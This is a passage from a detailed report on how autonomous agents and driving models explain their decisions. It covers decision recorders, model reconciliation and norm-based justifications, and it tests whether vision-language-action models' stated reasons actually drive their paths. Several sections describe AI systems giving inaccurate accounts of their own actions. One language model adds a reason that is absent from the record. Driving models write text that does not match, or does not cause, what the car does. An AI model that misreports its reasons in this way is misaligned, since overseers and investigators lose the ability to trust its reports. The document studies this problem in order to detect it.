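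The fields for decisions, sensors and motors are all optional. No field is dedicated to rejected options, though a manufacturer could record them in a spare field that it defines itself. A robot could therefore comply with the draft and still be unable to answer "why not A?" When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, so investigators may lose the record of an incident that nobody notices quickly. The suggested default is to log movement and short-range sensors every two seconds. That rate may suit a slow robot, but it would have produced only two or three readings in the 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash.

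Winfield and colleagues want data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. They also want robots to use the recorder to answer users' questions, and they concede in a footnote that this would break the one-way rule. A builder could avoid the conflict by writing each decision to two stores, a sealed one for investigators and one the robot can read to answer questions.

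The group has also rehearsed investigations. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged an accident involving a volunteer who wore a powered upper-body frame. Other volunteers then investigated, using the black box data and interviews with the wearer and witnesses.

IEEE 7001, a 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels of transparency rather than defining a data format. The levels run from 0 to 5 for each of several groups of people, including users and accident investigators. For users, level 3 calls for a brief explanation, on request, of the system's latest action, and level 4 for an account of what the system would do in a situation the user describes. The standard leaves others to decide which level a particular product needs.

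Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose the most demanding design in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*. Every component sends its information to a "Central Executive", which contains the software that makes the main decisions and the software that explains them. Components may exchange information directly only if they send it to the executive at the same time. The executive chooses among plans according to explicit beliefs and goals, and the design confines neural networks to narrower jobs such as recognising objects.

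Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover that patrols a store of nuclear waste. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a point too close to a storage drum. The explainer would pass the instruction to go there to the decision-making software as a dry run, then report which rule blocked it. Debrief reran past decisions for much the same purpose, but a dry run lets the inspector test a rule before anyone is in danger. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, and they expected the dry run to require changes to existing agent software.

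| Recorder, standard or design | What it stores or demands | Can it answer "why not A?" |
|---|---|---|
| Crash data recorder | Speed, braking and similar readings around a crash | No |
| Ethical black box, draft of 2022 | Time-stamped robot data, with an optional decision and reason | Only if the maker adds the rejected options |
| IEEE 7001 | A level of transparency for each group of people | Perhaps, at the levels that require explanations |
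| Luckcuck and colleagues' architecture | All the system's information, including beliefs and the events that triggered each plan | Yes, if someone builds it as designed |

### Correcting the commander's beliefs

The supply vehicle answered as if the commander wanted to know its figures, but she may have asked because hers were different. Suppose she believes that the risk on Route A is only 0.03. She would then score A at 40 + 200 × 0.03 = 46, well below B's 59, and think the vehicle had made an obvious mistake. The vehicle needs to correct only her belief about the risk. With a risk of 0.15, A scores 70 in her model too, and B becomes the best route.

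Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, built a theory on cases like this. They thought it wholly inadequate for an agent to explain a plan only in terms of its own model, which they called a soliloquy. Model reconciliation means finding the smallest set of corrections to the listener's model that makes the agent's plan the best one in it. In symbols, if $\pi^*$ is the agent's plan, $M_H$ is the listener's model and $D$ is the set of differences between that model and the agent's, the explanation is

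$$\mathcal{E}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{E} \subseteq D} |\mathcal{E}| \quad \text{such that } \pi^* \text{ is optimal in } M_H + \mathcal{E}.$$

The listener may have several false beliefs. Suppose the commander also thinks that Route B takes 50 minutes, when it takes 55. The vehicle can search through each combination of corrections.

| Correction | Score of A in her model | Score of B in her model | Best route |
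|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 54 | A |
| Time on B | 46 | 59 | A |
| Risk on A | 70 | 54 | B |
| Both | 70 | 59 | B |

Correcting the risk on A is enough, so the vehicle doesn't need to mention the time on B. If it corrected only her beliefs about the chosen route, she would still think A was better. Correcting everything would work here, but with hundreds of differences to correct, she would have trouble finding the one that mattered.

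The shortest explanation leaves the commander with a false belief about B, which could cause trouble later. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in an empirical study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, note that a correction made to explain one plan can invalidate the explanation of an earlier one. They describe a longer kind of explanation that later explanations cannot invalidate, but did not test it in their experiments.

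The experiments used a mock search-and-rescue mission in which a robot works inside a damaged building. Rubble has blocked some passages, so the human commander's map is out of date. In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each had to explain 12 plans to a teammate by marking corrections on the teammate's map. The researchers asked 12 of the people to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and this group mostly marked every difference between the maps. The researchers asked the other 10 to do the same using as little information as possible, and most of their explanations matched the minimal sets that the theory predicts. Some people also wrote notes comparing the plan's cost with that of alternatives, which map corrections do not include.

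In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether robot plans on 12 maps were the best possible or just workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they asked for an explanation. People who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged the plans correctly, although the researchers show the percentages only in a chart. Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

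This shows that people can use corrections to a map to judge a plan. It doesn't show how much the corrections helped, because everyone could ask for them and there was no comparison group without explanations. The robot's map was always right, so the growth in trust was harmless, but the study couldn't test whether people would have noticed a robot that was confidently wrong.

A robot can avoid the need for an explanation by doing what people expect. In the second study, the best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections, whereas plans that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. Participants still asked for an explanation of these plans about a third of the time, perhaps because they were unsure they had found the best route themselves. The supply vehicle could likewise take Route A to please its commander,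 but its risk of attack would be seven times higher.

One demanding assumption of model reconciliation is that the agent knows what the listener believes. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating those beliefs from past interactions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* describes work by Sreedharan on explanations that suit a set of possible listeners. If the supply vehicle does not know which figure the commander has wrong, it can ask her, which is simpler than modelling her beliefs.

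Model reconciliation also assumes that the agent's own model is correct. If a patrol cleared Route A that morning, the commander's 0.03 may be right and the vehicle's 0.15 out of date. Model reconciliation would then replace her true belief with a false one. It would be safer for the vehicle to ask about the difference: "I have 0.15 for Route A, from a report of 3 May. Do you have something newer?"

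### Adding rules to the record

Another route, D, passes a hospital. It takes 30 minutes with a risk of 0.05 and scores 40, better than A or B. The vehicle did not take it because its orders forbid military traffic on that road. An answer to "why not D?" has to cite that order, since the vehicle would have chosen D by score alone.

Justified agency also requires an agent to explain how laws, orders and customs affected its decisions. Langley suggests storing these rules in much the same form as the agent's goals and including them in the record of each decision. The agent could then retrieve a rule the same way it retrieves a travel time. When rules conflict, the record should also show which one prevailed and why.

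Langley hypothesizes that a system that can explain its decisions and follow society's norms will also be able to justify its conduct in terms of those norms, with no further machinery. He insists that this needs testing, even though it may sound true by definition, because questions about norms might require new kinds of answer, or planning around norms might involve more than adding them to a list of goals. He proposes adding each ability to an agent separately, then combining them and checking whether the agent gives acceptable justifications.

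In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) built a small system of this kind. A simulated robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but it can afford only one of them. One rule requires it to leave with everything the person wants, but a stronger rule forbids it to leave with anything it has not bought, so it buys only the glasses. When asked why it did not bring everything, it replies that it could have, but only by breaking more important rules. If the person persists, it describes the plan it would have followed, in which it buys the watch and steals the glasses, and explains why that would have been worse.

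Human judges found these answers more intelligible than simpler variants, and the answers also gave them a better understanding of the robot and more trust that it would obey norms. The result is encouraging for Langley's hypothesis, but the robot's world was a single shop where the outcome of every action was certain. Kasenberg and colleagues also had to write special procedures for comparing plans by the rules they break and for putting rules into English, and whether those count as further machinery is debatable.

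Their robot treats the rule against stealing as a priority, so no amount of shopping can outweigh it. The supply vehicle's designers must also choose how much weight to give the hospital rule. If breaking it carried a penalty of 15 points, D would score 55 and beat B, but if the rule were absolute, D could never win. A justification should make clear which kind of rule the vehicle has, because "I avoid the hospital road" could describe either.

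*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed that an ethical black box record the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident. The 2022 draft standard has no separate field for these states, only an optional field for the reason.

### When the record misleads

An absolute bar can leave a gap in the record, because many planners save time by removing forbidden options before the search begins. Route D would then never receive a score, and the vehicle would have no entry from which to answer the commander's question. An engineer can look for such gaps by listing the plausible routes on a map and checking that each one appears in the record, either with a score or with the rule that excluded it.

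The total score can conceal what the agent gave up. "B scored 59 and A scored 70" is accurate, but it does not tell the commander that the vehicle spent 15 minutes to reduce the risk of attack by 13 percentage points. Nor does it tell her that the weight of 200 makes each percentage point worth two minutes. Somebody chose that weight, and the record should say who and on what grounds. It would also help to show how far the choice depends on it. With a weight of $w$, A wins if

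$$40 + 0.15w < 55 + 0.02w, \quad \text{which means} \quad w < 115.$$

A commander who thinks a percentage point of risk is worth only one minute would use a weight of 100 and choose A. When two options have similar totals but very different components, the choice may depend more on the weight than on the facts.

The vehicle's risk figure for Route A may also be out of date. Checking this requires comparing many predictions with what happened, since the record of one decision is not enough. Suppose 40 vehicles have used Route A without an attack. If the risk on each trip were 0.15 and the trips were independent, the chance of this would be $0.85^{40}$, or about 0.15%, so the estimate is almost certainly too high. Forty trips would be too few to test the estimate of 0.02 for Route B, because there would be a 45% chance of seeing no attacks even if the estimate were correct. A proper test would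 take several hundred trips.

Last, an agent can retrieve the right entry and still misstate it. Van Lent's game and Kasenberg's robot phrase their answers with templates, which are stiff but can contain only what the designers allowed. A builder who wants more natural conversation might give the record to a language model. The model could write, "I took Route B because Route A was too dangerous and its surface was in poor condition." The record has no entry for road surfaces, so the model has added a reason that often appears in explanations of this kind. The commander may then send engineers to repair a road that is in good condition.

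"Too dangerous" is a subtler addition. The vehicle would have accepted Route A's 15% risk if Route B had taken more than 66 minutes, but the phrase implies that A exceeded a fixed limit on risk. A commander who believes in that limit may send the vehicle out when B is slow, confident that it will avoid A.

Builders can catch the invented road surface by requiring the model to cite a record entry for every reason it gives, and having ordinary software reject any reason without one. That check would not catch "too dangerous", because the record contains a risk for Route A. To catch it, the software has to test what the sentence implies, for example by rerunning the planner with B at 70 minutes to see whether the vehicle still avoids A. For the most consequential answers, a template may be better, with the language model used only to work out what the person asked.

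## Getting explanations from a learned driving policy

The supply vehicle could answer its commander because its planner scored each route by a rule that its designers had written down. A car that drives by a learned policy may have no such rule. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, and it brakes instead of swerving. Its log can hold the camera images that entered the network, the braking command that came out and the millions of numbers computed in between. But the network may never have scored swerving, and if it has a goal such as protecting pedestrians, engineers may be unable to find that goal among the numbers. They can still change the input and rerun the decision, as Debrief did, but the input consists only of pixels, so there is no list of facts from which to remove one.

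Langley thought opaque policies were unsuitable for explainable agents, but engineers have several ways to get a partial explanation from one. Most are post hoc methods, which Sado and colleagues describe as able to explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. Engineers can therefore use them on almost any network, but the explanations may misrepresent how the network reached its decision.

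### Copying the policy with a decision tree

Engineers can train a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network. They might record 10,000 moments of driving, describe each by a few named quantities such as speed and distance to the nearest pedestrian, and fit a decision tree that predicts the network's action. One branch might be "if a pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead and speed is above 8 metres per second, brake". A person can follow that branch and see what change in distance or speed would have led to a different action.

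The tree is informative only where it agrees with the network, and an average can hide where they disagree. If the two agree at 9,700 of 10,000 moments, the tree is 97% accurate. But if 100 of the 10,000 were emergencies and the tree was wrong in 60 of them, it matched the network in only 40% of emergencies, which are the moments people are most likely to ask about. The tree's terms can also mislead. It refers to the distance to a pedestrian, but the network may have responded to something that usually appears with pedestrians, such as crossing stripes.

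In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network. A tree that matches the network on average can still make serious mistakes, so they gave more weight to situations in which a wrong action would do more harm. In the video game Pong, their tree played as well as the network. Developers with such a tree can discard the network and let the tree act, so that the policy is its own explanation. This is much harder for a car that drives from camera images, because other software must first turn the images into named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead.

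### Modelling what actions lead to

A decision tree can show when the car brakes but not what braking achieves. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal model to explain what actions achieve. The designers draw a graph of how each action affects the world and how those effects lead to reward. The software then fits an equation to each link using data from the agent's training.

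For the car, one chain would run from braking to speed, from speed to stopping distance and from stopping distance to a possible collision. If the car slows at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in

$$\frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ metres},$$

which is two metres short of the pedestrian. Suppose another equation predicts that swerving would take the car within 0.3 metres of a van. The answer to "why not swerve?" could then compare the two outcomes.

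Madumal and colleagues tested such explanations on 120 people who watched an agent play the strategy game StarCraft II. Causal explanations helped people predict the agent's actions more than simpler explanations did. But the designers chose the graph, and its equations describe the world rather than the network. If the network had braked because of a shadow just before the pedestrian appeared, the causal model would still produce the sentence about stopping two metres short of her.

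### Choosing which moments to show

A reviewer deciding whether to approve a policy may learn more from watching it in a few difficult situations than from an explanation of one action. *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), by Dan Amir and Ofra Amir, presents a way to pick those situations automatically. It gives each situation $s$ an importance of

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$. On an empty motorway the best action might be worth −2 and the worst −3, for an importance of 1. With the pedestrian ahead, braking might be worth −8 and accelerating −60, for an importance of 52. A short video summary would therefore include the pedestrian and leave out the motorway.

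Amir and Amir's summaries of agents playing Ms. Pac-Man helped people tell which agents played better. A summary shows only what the agent does, so viewers must guess its reasons. It also has the agent's blind spots, because the scenes are chosen using the values the agent assigns to its possible actions. If a car had never learned that passing a stopped school bus is dangerous, it would assign similar values to passing and waiting, and the summary would omit the scene that the reviewer most needed to see.

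### Splitting the reward into parts

HIGHLIGHTS uses only the agent's total value for each action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, train the network to predict each part of the reward separately. The agent adds up the predictions and takes the action with the highest total. For the car, the values might be as follows, all negative because each one represents a penalty:

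| Action | Progress | Comfort | Collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | −4 | −3 | −1 | −8 |
| Swerving | −1 | −4 | −9 | −14 |
| Braking minus swerving | −3 | +1 | +8 | +6 |

Braking scores 3 points lower than swerving on progress, 1 higher on comfort and 8 higher on collision, so it wins by 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The 8 points for collision alone exceed the 3 lost on progress, so the car can leave out comfort and say, "I braked because swerving was more likely to cause a collision, although braking took more time." It could add that it would have swerved if the collision value for swerving had been better than −3.

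These figures are faithful to the decision, because the network used their total to make it. For the total to be right, though, every part must assume the same future. The network therefore updates the value of each part $c$ towards

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*), \quad \text{where} \quad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_k Q_k(s',a').$$

Here $r_c$ is the reward just received for that part, $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, $s'$ is the next situation and $a^*$ is the action with the highest total value there. If each part's value were instead calculated using the next action that is best for that part alone, the collision value might be based on the car parking and the progress value on the car speeding away.

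The table does not show why swerving scored −9 on collision, or whether that score was right. An engineer could apply SHAP to the score to see whether the van was responsible. But a network that learned by imitating human drivers may produce a path directly, without assigning values to alternatives. An engineer could train a second network to estimate the missing values. These estimates would describe the likely consequences of each action, but the driving network would not have used them to choose. HIGHLIGHTS also needs action values, so it has the same problem. Since many driving networks learn mainly by imitation, researchers have also tried training them to give reasons in words.

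### From captions to driving models

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) built an early system that explains its driving in sentences. They had people watch about 7,000 dashcam videos and write what the car did and why, for example that it slowed because the light ahead was red. They trained one network to control the car and another to write similar sentences.

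Kim and colleagues distinguished introspective explanations, which draw on the controller's internal state, from rationalisations, which do not. To make their explanations introspective, they trained the network that writes them to attend to the same parts of the image as the controller. This rules out some bad explanations, such as blaming a traffic light that the controller ignored, but the two networks can still attend to the same pedestrian for different reasons. The controller might respond to her position while the other network writes that she is waving.

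Another problem is that the people who wrote the training sentences were not driving, so they had to infer why the driver slowed. A network that imitated them perfectly would learn to guess a human driver's reasons, which may not be the controller's. Later models have far more training text, but people or other models still write it based on someone else's driving.

### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

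A driving vision-language-action model (VLA) is a single system that turns camera images into both text and a driving trajectory. NVIDIA's model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) first writes a short explanation, then uses it as one of the inputs for producing the trajectory.

NVIDIA began with the training text. Earlier datasets contained vague advice such as "be cautious", irrelevant details such as sunny weather, and causes that the driver could not yet have seen. Annotators for NVIDIA's Chain of Causation data work in two stages. They first watch two seconds of video, which usually end about half a second before the driver changes speed or direction, and mark anything that could affect the decision, such as a red light. Then they watch the next six seconds, choose what the driver did from a list of seven speed and eight steering decisions, and write an explanation using evidence from the first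 two seconds.

People checked or wrote about a tenth of the labels. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote most of the rest, and was given the driver's actual path to help it identify the decision. The resulting dataset had 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA also used GPT-5 to grade the labels through true-or-false questions, and its grades matched human grades 92% of the time.

The language backbone, Cosmos-Reason, reads the images and the car's recent motion and writes the explanation. A separate trajectory decoder then sets the acceleration and curvature of the path for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. It uses flow matching, a method related to the diffusion models that generate images. In training, the software mixes a human driver's controls $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t = ta + (1-t)\epsilon$, and the decoder learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real controls,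 $a - \epsilon$.

Suppose the right acceleration is −3 metres per second squared and the noise is +1. The direction is then −4. When the car is driving, the decoder starts from noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the predicted distance. A perfect decoder would move from +1 to 0.6, then to 0.2, and so on, reaching −3 on the tenth step. At every step it can use the backbone's internal representation of the images, the car's motion and the explanation.

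The model then goes through supervised training, learning to imitate the recorded explanations and paths together. This teaches it to write fluent text but does not ensure that the text and path agree. In one example, the model correctly explained that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path it predicted stopped halfway and never resumed.

NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each scene, and training favours those that earn more reward than the group's average. One reward comes from another AI model, which grades the explanation from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. The second is 1 if the manoeuvre described in the text matches the path in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The third favours paths that are smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to the human driver's. The paper reports these results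 for a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Grade for explanation | Text matches path | Average distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Adding a reward for the explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Adding a reward for matching as well | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Adding a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

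When NVIDIA rewarded only the explanation, the explanation's grade rose by 45%, but it matched the car's path less often than before. Anyone who judged the cars by reading their explanations would have missed this decline. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between the explanation and the path, agreement rose from the original 0.62 to 0.85.

Even the higher figure covers only what the car does, not why. If the car brakes, "braking for the cyclist" and "braking for the red light" both count as matches. The grade for the explanation covers causes, but it measures similarity to someone else's account. NVIDIA reported in August 2026 that its newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433 on a benchmark of driving explanations, while OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. GPT-5.5 was not producing the driving path, so a good score on this benchmark is not evidence that an explanation is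 faithful.

### Whether the reasons improve the driving

If giving reasons makes a car drive better, that would be some evidence that the text affects the path. NVIDIA's own tests suggest a modest benefit. For each difficult recorded scene, NVIDIA had the model generate six paths and measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's. The average distance was 0.994 metres for a model that produced only paths and 0.868 metres for one that also gave reasons.

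A third model named its manoeuvres, such as "steer left", without giving reasons, and reached 0.928 metres. About half of the improvement therefore came without any explanation of why the car should act. The rest may have come from the reasons, but the text also gave the model that gave them extra training information and more computation before it chose a path.

The results from simulation, where the model controls a car, are harder to interpret. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a guide to the Alpamayo models, cites the paper for a 35% reduction in close encounters. In an earlier version of the paper, 35% was the reduction in driving off the road, and close encounters fell by 25%. That 25% was a drop from 4% to 3% across 75 scenes, with error margins of 3 and 2 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The other vehicles in those simulations followed their recorded paths and could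 not react to the car.

The whole system needed 99 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics processor, including 70 milliseconds to generate an explanation of about 40 tokens (words or parts of words). A car travelling at 30 mph covers almost a metre in 70 milliseconds. The time limit also restricts what the explanation can include, since 40 tokens leave little room to describe alternatives or the model's confidence.

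### Which released models had the extra training

The name Alpamayo now covers several models, and not all of them received the reinforcement learning described in the paper. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* states that the first released version, which has 10 billion parameters, received only supervised training. The paper's gains from reinforcement learning therefore do not apply to this model, although NVIDIA originally called it Alpamayo-R1, like the paper. A researcher who finds that its text and path disagree has not tested reinforcement learning, NVIDIA's remedy for that mismatch.

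Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, received reinforcement learning, as did Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights followed in August. But NVIDIA's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), repeats the paper's 45% and 37% improvements, followed by a reminder to "update the number when have 10B model". Neither the card nor NVIDIA's technical introduction to Alpamayo 2 Super gives a separate figure for how often the released model's text and path match, although the introduction suggests comparing the model's stated manoeuvre with its path as a check. A builder who wants to rely on either model's explanations should run that check on her own driving data.

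### Text after, beside or before the action

The text a driving policy displays does not reveal how the software produced it. In their survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) warn that text can look like reasoning even if a separate planner or action component chose the action. What a builder can claim about the text depends on when it appears and what it can influence.

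| Design | How it works | What the builder can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text after the action | A component describes an action that the car has already chosen | The text fits the action and the scene | Whether the text reflects the car's reasons |
| Text beside the action | One network produces the text and the action from shared internal data | Both could draw on the same information | Whether they used the same parts of it |
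| Action conditioned on text | The model writes the text, then uses it as an input when choosing the action | The text could have influenced the action | Whether it did, and by how much |

Text written after the action, like SHAP's figures, is not necessarily a rationalisation. Kim and colleagues generated their sentences with a separate network, but that network used the controller's attention. A component that used the values from a decomposed reward would have better grounds for its sentences, because the controller would have used those values to choose its action. A component given only the video and the braking command could only infer the controller's reasons, as a well-informed witness would.

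Even when a single network produces both the driving action and the text explaining it, one can change without the other, so the text may not give the real reason for the action. For example, the network might detect a red light and a cyclist, brake because of the cyclist, and produce text that cites the light.

Alpamayo's explanation can influence its path, which makes a stronger claim possible. But the decoder also receives information from the images, so it could brake for a pedestrian regardless of the text. The decision to brake might also be fixed in the backbone before it generates the first word, so the explanation would precede the path but follow the decision. Independent tests are needed to establish whether the text affects the path in Alpamayo and similar models.

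A single model can produce text in more than one of these ways. Alpamayo 2 Super writes an explanation before generating a path, but it can also answer questions about a scene and label recorded drives. NVIDIA says that when the model labels a drive, it receives by default the path the car went on to take. Those explanations are, by design, written after the action. An investigator who finds an Alpamayo explanation in a log would need to know which task produced it.

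### Text in cars on the road

Some cars have already generated such text on public roads. In 2024 the British company Wayve described road tests of LINGO-2, a model that produced a path and a commentary on its driving. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo in a car on urban streets and reported that it drove without human intervention, but did not say how far. At one junction the model generated a reasoning trace as the car stopped for a red light and later turned. NVIDIA's paper presents the trace as evidence for engineers and does not describe passengers reading it.

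A car based on NVIDIA's Alpamayo models may not show its buyer the reasons for its decisions. NVIDIA lists spoken reasoning and answers to passengers' questions as possible uses, but its published models run in data centres. Carmakers can use them to train smaller models for their vehicles, a process called distillation. NVIDIA expects the first production cars with these smaller models around late 2026 or early 2027.

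The smaller model may not write anything, since engineers can train it to copy only the larger model's paths or internal data, which would save the time needed to generate text. Tang and colleagues describe a growing group of methods that use written reasoning in training, then replace it with shorter text or internal data when the vehicle is driving. One example, OneVL, scored 88.84 on a planning benchmark and took 4.46 seconds per decision, while a comparable model that wrote out its reasoning scored 88.29 and took 6.58 seconds.

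A carmaker could still send a recording to the larger model and ask why the car braked. The answer might help an engineer find a likely cause. But the larger model was not driving, so the carmaker should not present the answer to a passenger or investigator as the car's own reason.

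## Testing whether the stated reason produced the action

A car driven by a vision-language-action (VLA) model reaches a junction where the light is red and a cyclist is crossing. The model outputs "Stop for the red light ahead" and then a path, and the car stops. To test this stated reason, an assessor can ask whether it matches the scene, whether it matches what the car did, and whether a different stated reason would have changed what the car did.

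The light was red and the car stopped, so the text matches the scene and the action. But the car might have stopped for the cyclist regardless of the light's colour. To find out whether the light mattered, the assessor has to change something and run the model again.

When a car stops and its model says the reason is a red light, a researcher could edit the images to make the light green, which would test whether the car was responding to the light. Or she could leave the images alone and edit the text, which would test whether the model used that text when it chose a path. The results can differ because the text could name the true cause of an action without influencing it, just as a speedometer reports a car's speed without controlling it. Most experiments on driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) edit the text, so they mainly show how far the text controls the car.

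### When the text matches but its meaning has no influence

Alpamayo 1.5, the NVIDIA model that writes a short explanation before producing a path, has difficulty even matching its explanations to the scene. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of these explanations in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They counted an explanation as reliable only if its claims about the scene were accurate, its manoeuvre was safe and its reason plausibly justified the manoeuvre. Fifty failed, and in 43 of those the model had described the scene wrongly or without enough visual evidence, for example by placing a car directly ahead when it was in the next lane. Forty of the 52 explanations about following another vehicle were reliable, but only 16 of the 42 about changing lanes were. Yu and colleagues chose scenes for variety, so the failure rate in ordinary driving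 may differ.

They then compared the 100 reliable explanations with the paths. In 26 cases, the path did not carry out the stated manoeuvre.

Other models do better on this comparison, but that does not make their text more faithful. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) tested ORION, a driving VLA, in the CARLA simulator. ORION answers three questions about the scene before it plans. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its actual speed commands along 74% to 100% of the road, depending on scenario and distance to the hazard.

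Nguyen and colleagues then replaced ORION's answers while it drove along an empty road. When the new text described a pedestrian blocking the lane and called for a stop, ORION drove faster, averaging 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5. Another text slowed it down, and did so just as much after they shuffled the words into nonsense. Repeating the word "depicts" 150 times in each answer cut its speed to 3.5 metres per second. The text affected ORION's driving, but not through its meaning. Its text and speed usually agreed because both depended on the same images.

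A model's text can influence its driving even when the two often disagree. As Alpamayo 1.5 approached a stopped car in its lane, its text and speed agreed along as little as 13% of the road. This was partly a matter of timing, because the model had braked early and was already moving slowly while still outputting instructions to slow down. When Nguyen and colleagues edited the text, they found that it had a considerable influence on this model.

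### Editing the reason while the images stay the same

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carry out the most careful version of the editing experiment in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They run a model on a recorded scene and save its text and path, then edit the text to call for a different manoeuvre, such as "nudge right" instead of "nudge left". They keep the images, the record of the car's recent motion and the random seed the same, so only the text can account for a change in the path.

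To measure the change, they take the average distance between corresponding points on the new and original paths. But a model may react to any new wording, even if the meaning is the same. They therefore repeat the experiment with a paraphrase of the original text and subtract its effect. For a scene $s$ and an edit $T$, the result is

$$\Delta_T(s) = D\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big) - D\big(a_{\text{paraphrase}}(s),\, a_{\text{self}}(s)\big),$$

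where $D$ is the average distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path produced from the model's own text, and $a_T$ and $a_{\text{paraphrase}}$ are the paths produced from the edited text and the paraphrase. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6.

For Alpamayo 1.5, the largest average effect was 0.639 metres, when another language model rewrote the decision. To judge whether that is a lot, Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras and found that the path moved by 3.28 metres. Changing the meaning of the text therefore had

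$$\frac{0.639}{3.28} \approx 19\%$$

of the effect of removing the images.

They ran the same tests on three other models: ORION; AutoVLA, which writes out its reasoning and then its path as a single sequence; and Alpamayo 1, which did not receive the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo 1.5 did. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 drove through 349 events from NVIDIA's own dataset, ORION through 799 scenes from the public DriveLM dataset, and AutoVLA through both sets. The table gives the average effect of each edit in metres, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase.

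| Model | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA (NVIDIA data) | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo 1 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
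| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the text affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does. Rewriting ORION's decision moved the path slightly less than paraphrasing it did, which is why the figure is negative. This agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found in a different setting, so the evidence against ORION's explanations is fairly strong.

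Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model in which each of the three changes of meaning had a larger effect than deleting the text. Deleting its explanation moved the path barely more than a paraphrase did, while a false explanation moved it by half a metre or more. The model seems able to choose much the same path without an explanation, presumably because the images give it enough information, but a false explanation can still change the path.

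Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak. But the 19% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it is measured against the drastic step of blanking the cameras. Suppose a model plans to move half a metre to the left around a parked van, and the edited text specifies half a metre to the right. A model that followed the edit completely would end up one metre from its original path, and the average distance along the way would be smaller. It would score less than 31% on the same scale. If the edit replaced "continue" with "stop", following it completely could move the path by tens of metres. It would be better to compare each change in path with the change the edit specifies. The measure also ignores direction, so a path that moved the wrong way would count as much as one that followed the edit.

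### Removing the named object from the images

Manalu and colleagues also tested the models by removing objects from the scene. They found cases in which a model's text named one object, such as a stopped truck, as the reason for its manoeuvre. They then used an image-editing program to erase the object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera frame. People checked the results and rejected frames that still showed traces of the object, such as the glow from an erased car's tail light. The models then wrote new text and produced new paths. The experiment covered 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

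None of the new explanations cited the missing object, so the models were not simply repeating stock reasons. But a model that described whatever it saw would also pass this test, even if the object had never affected its driving.

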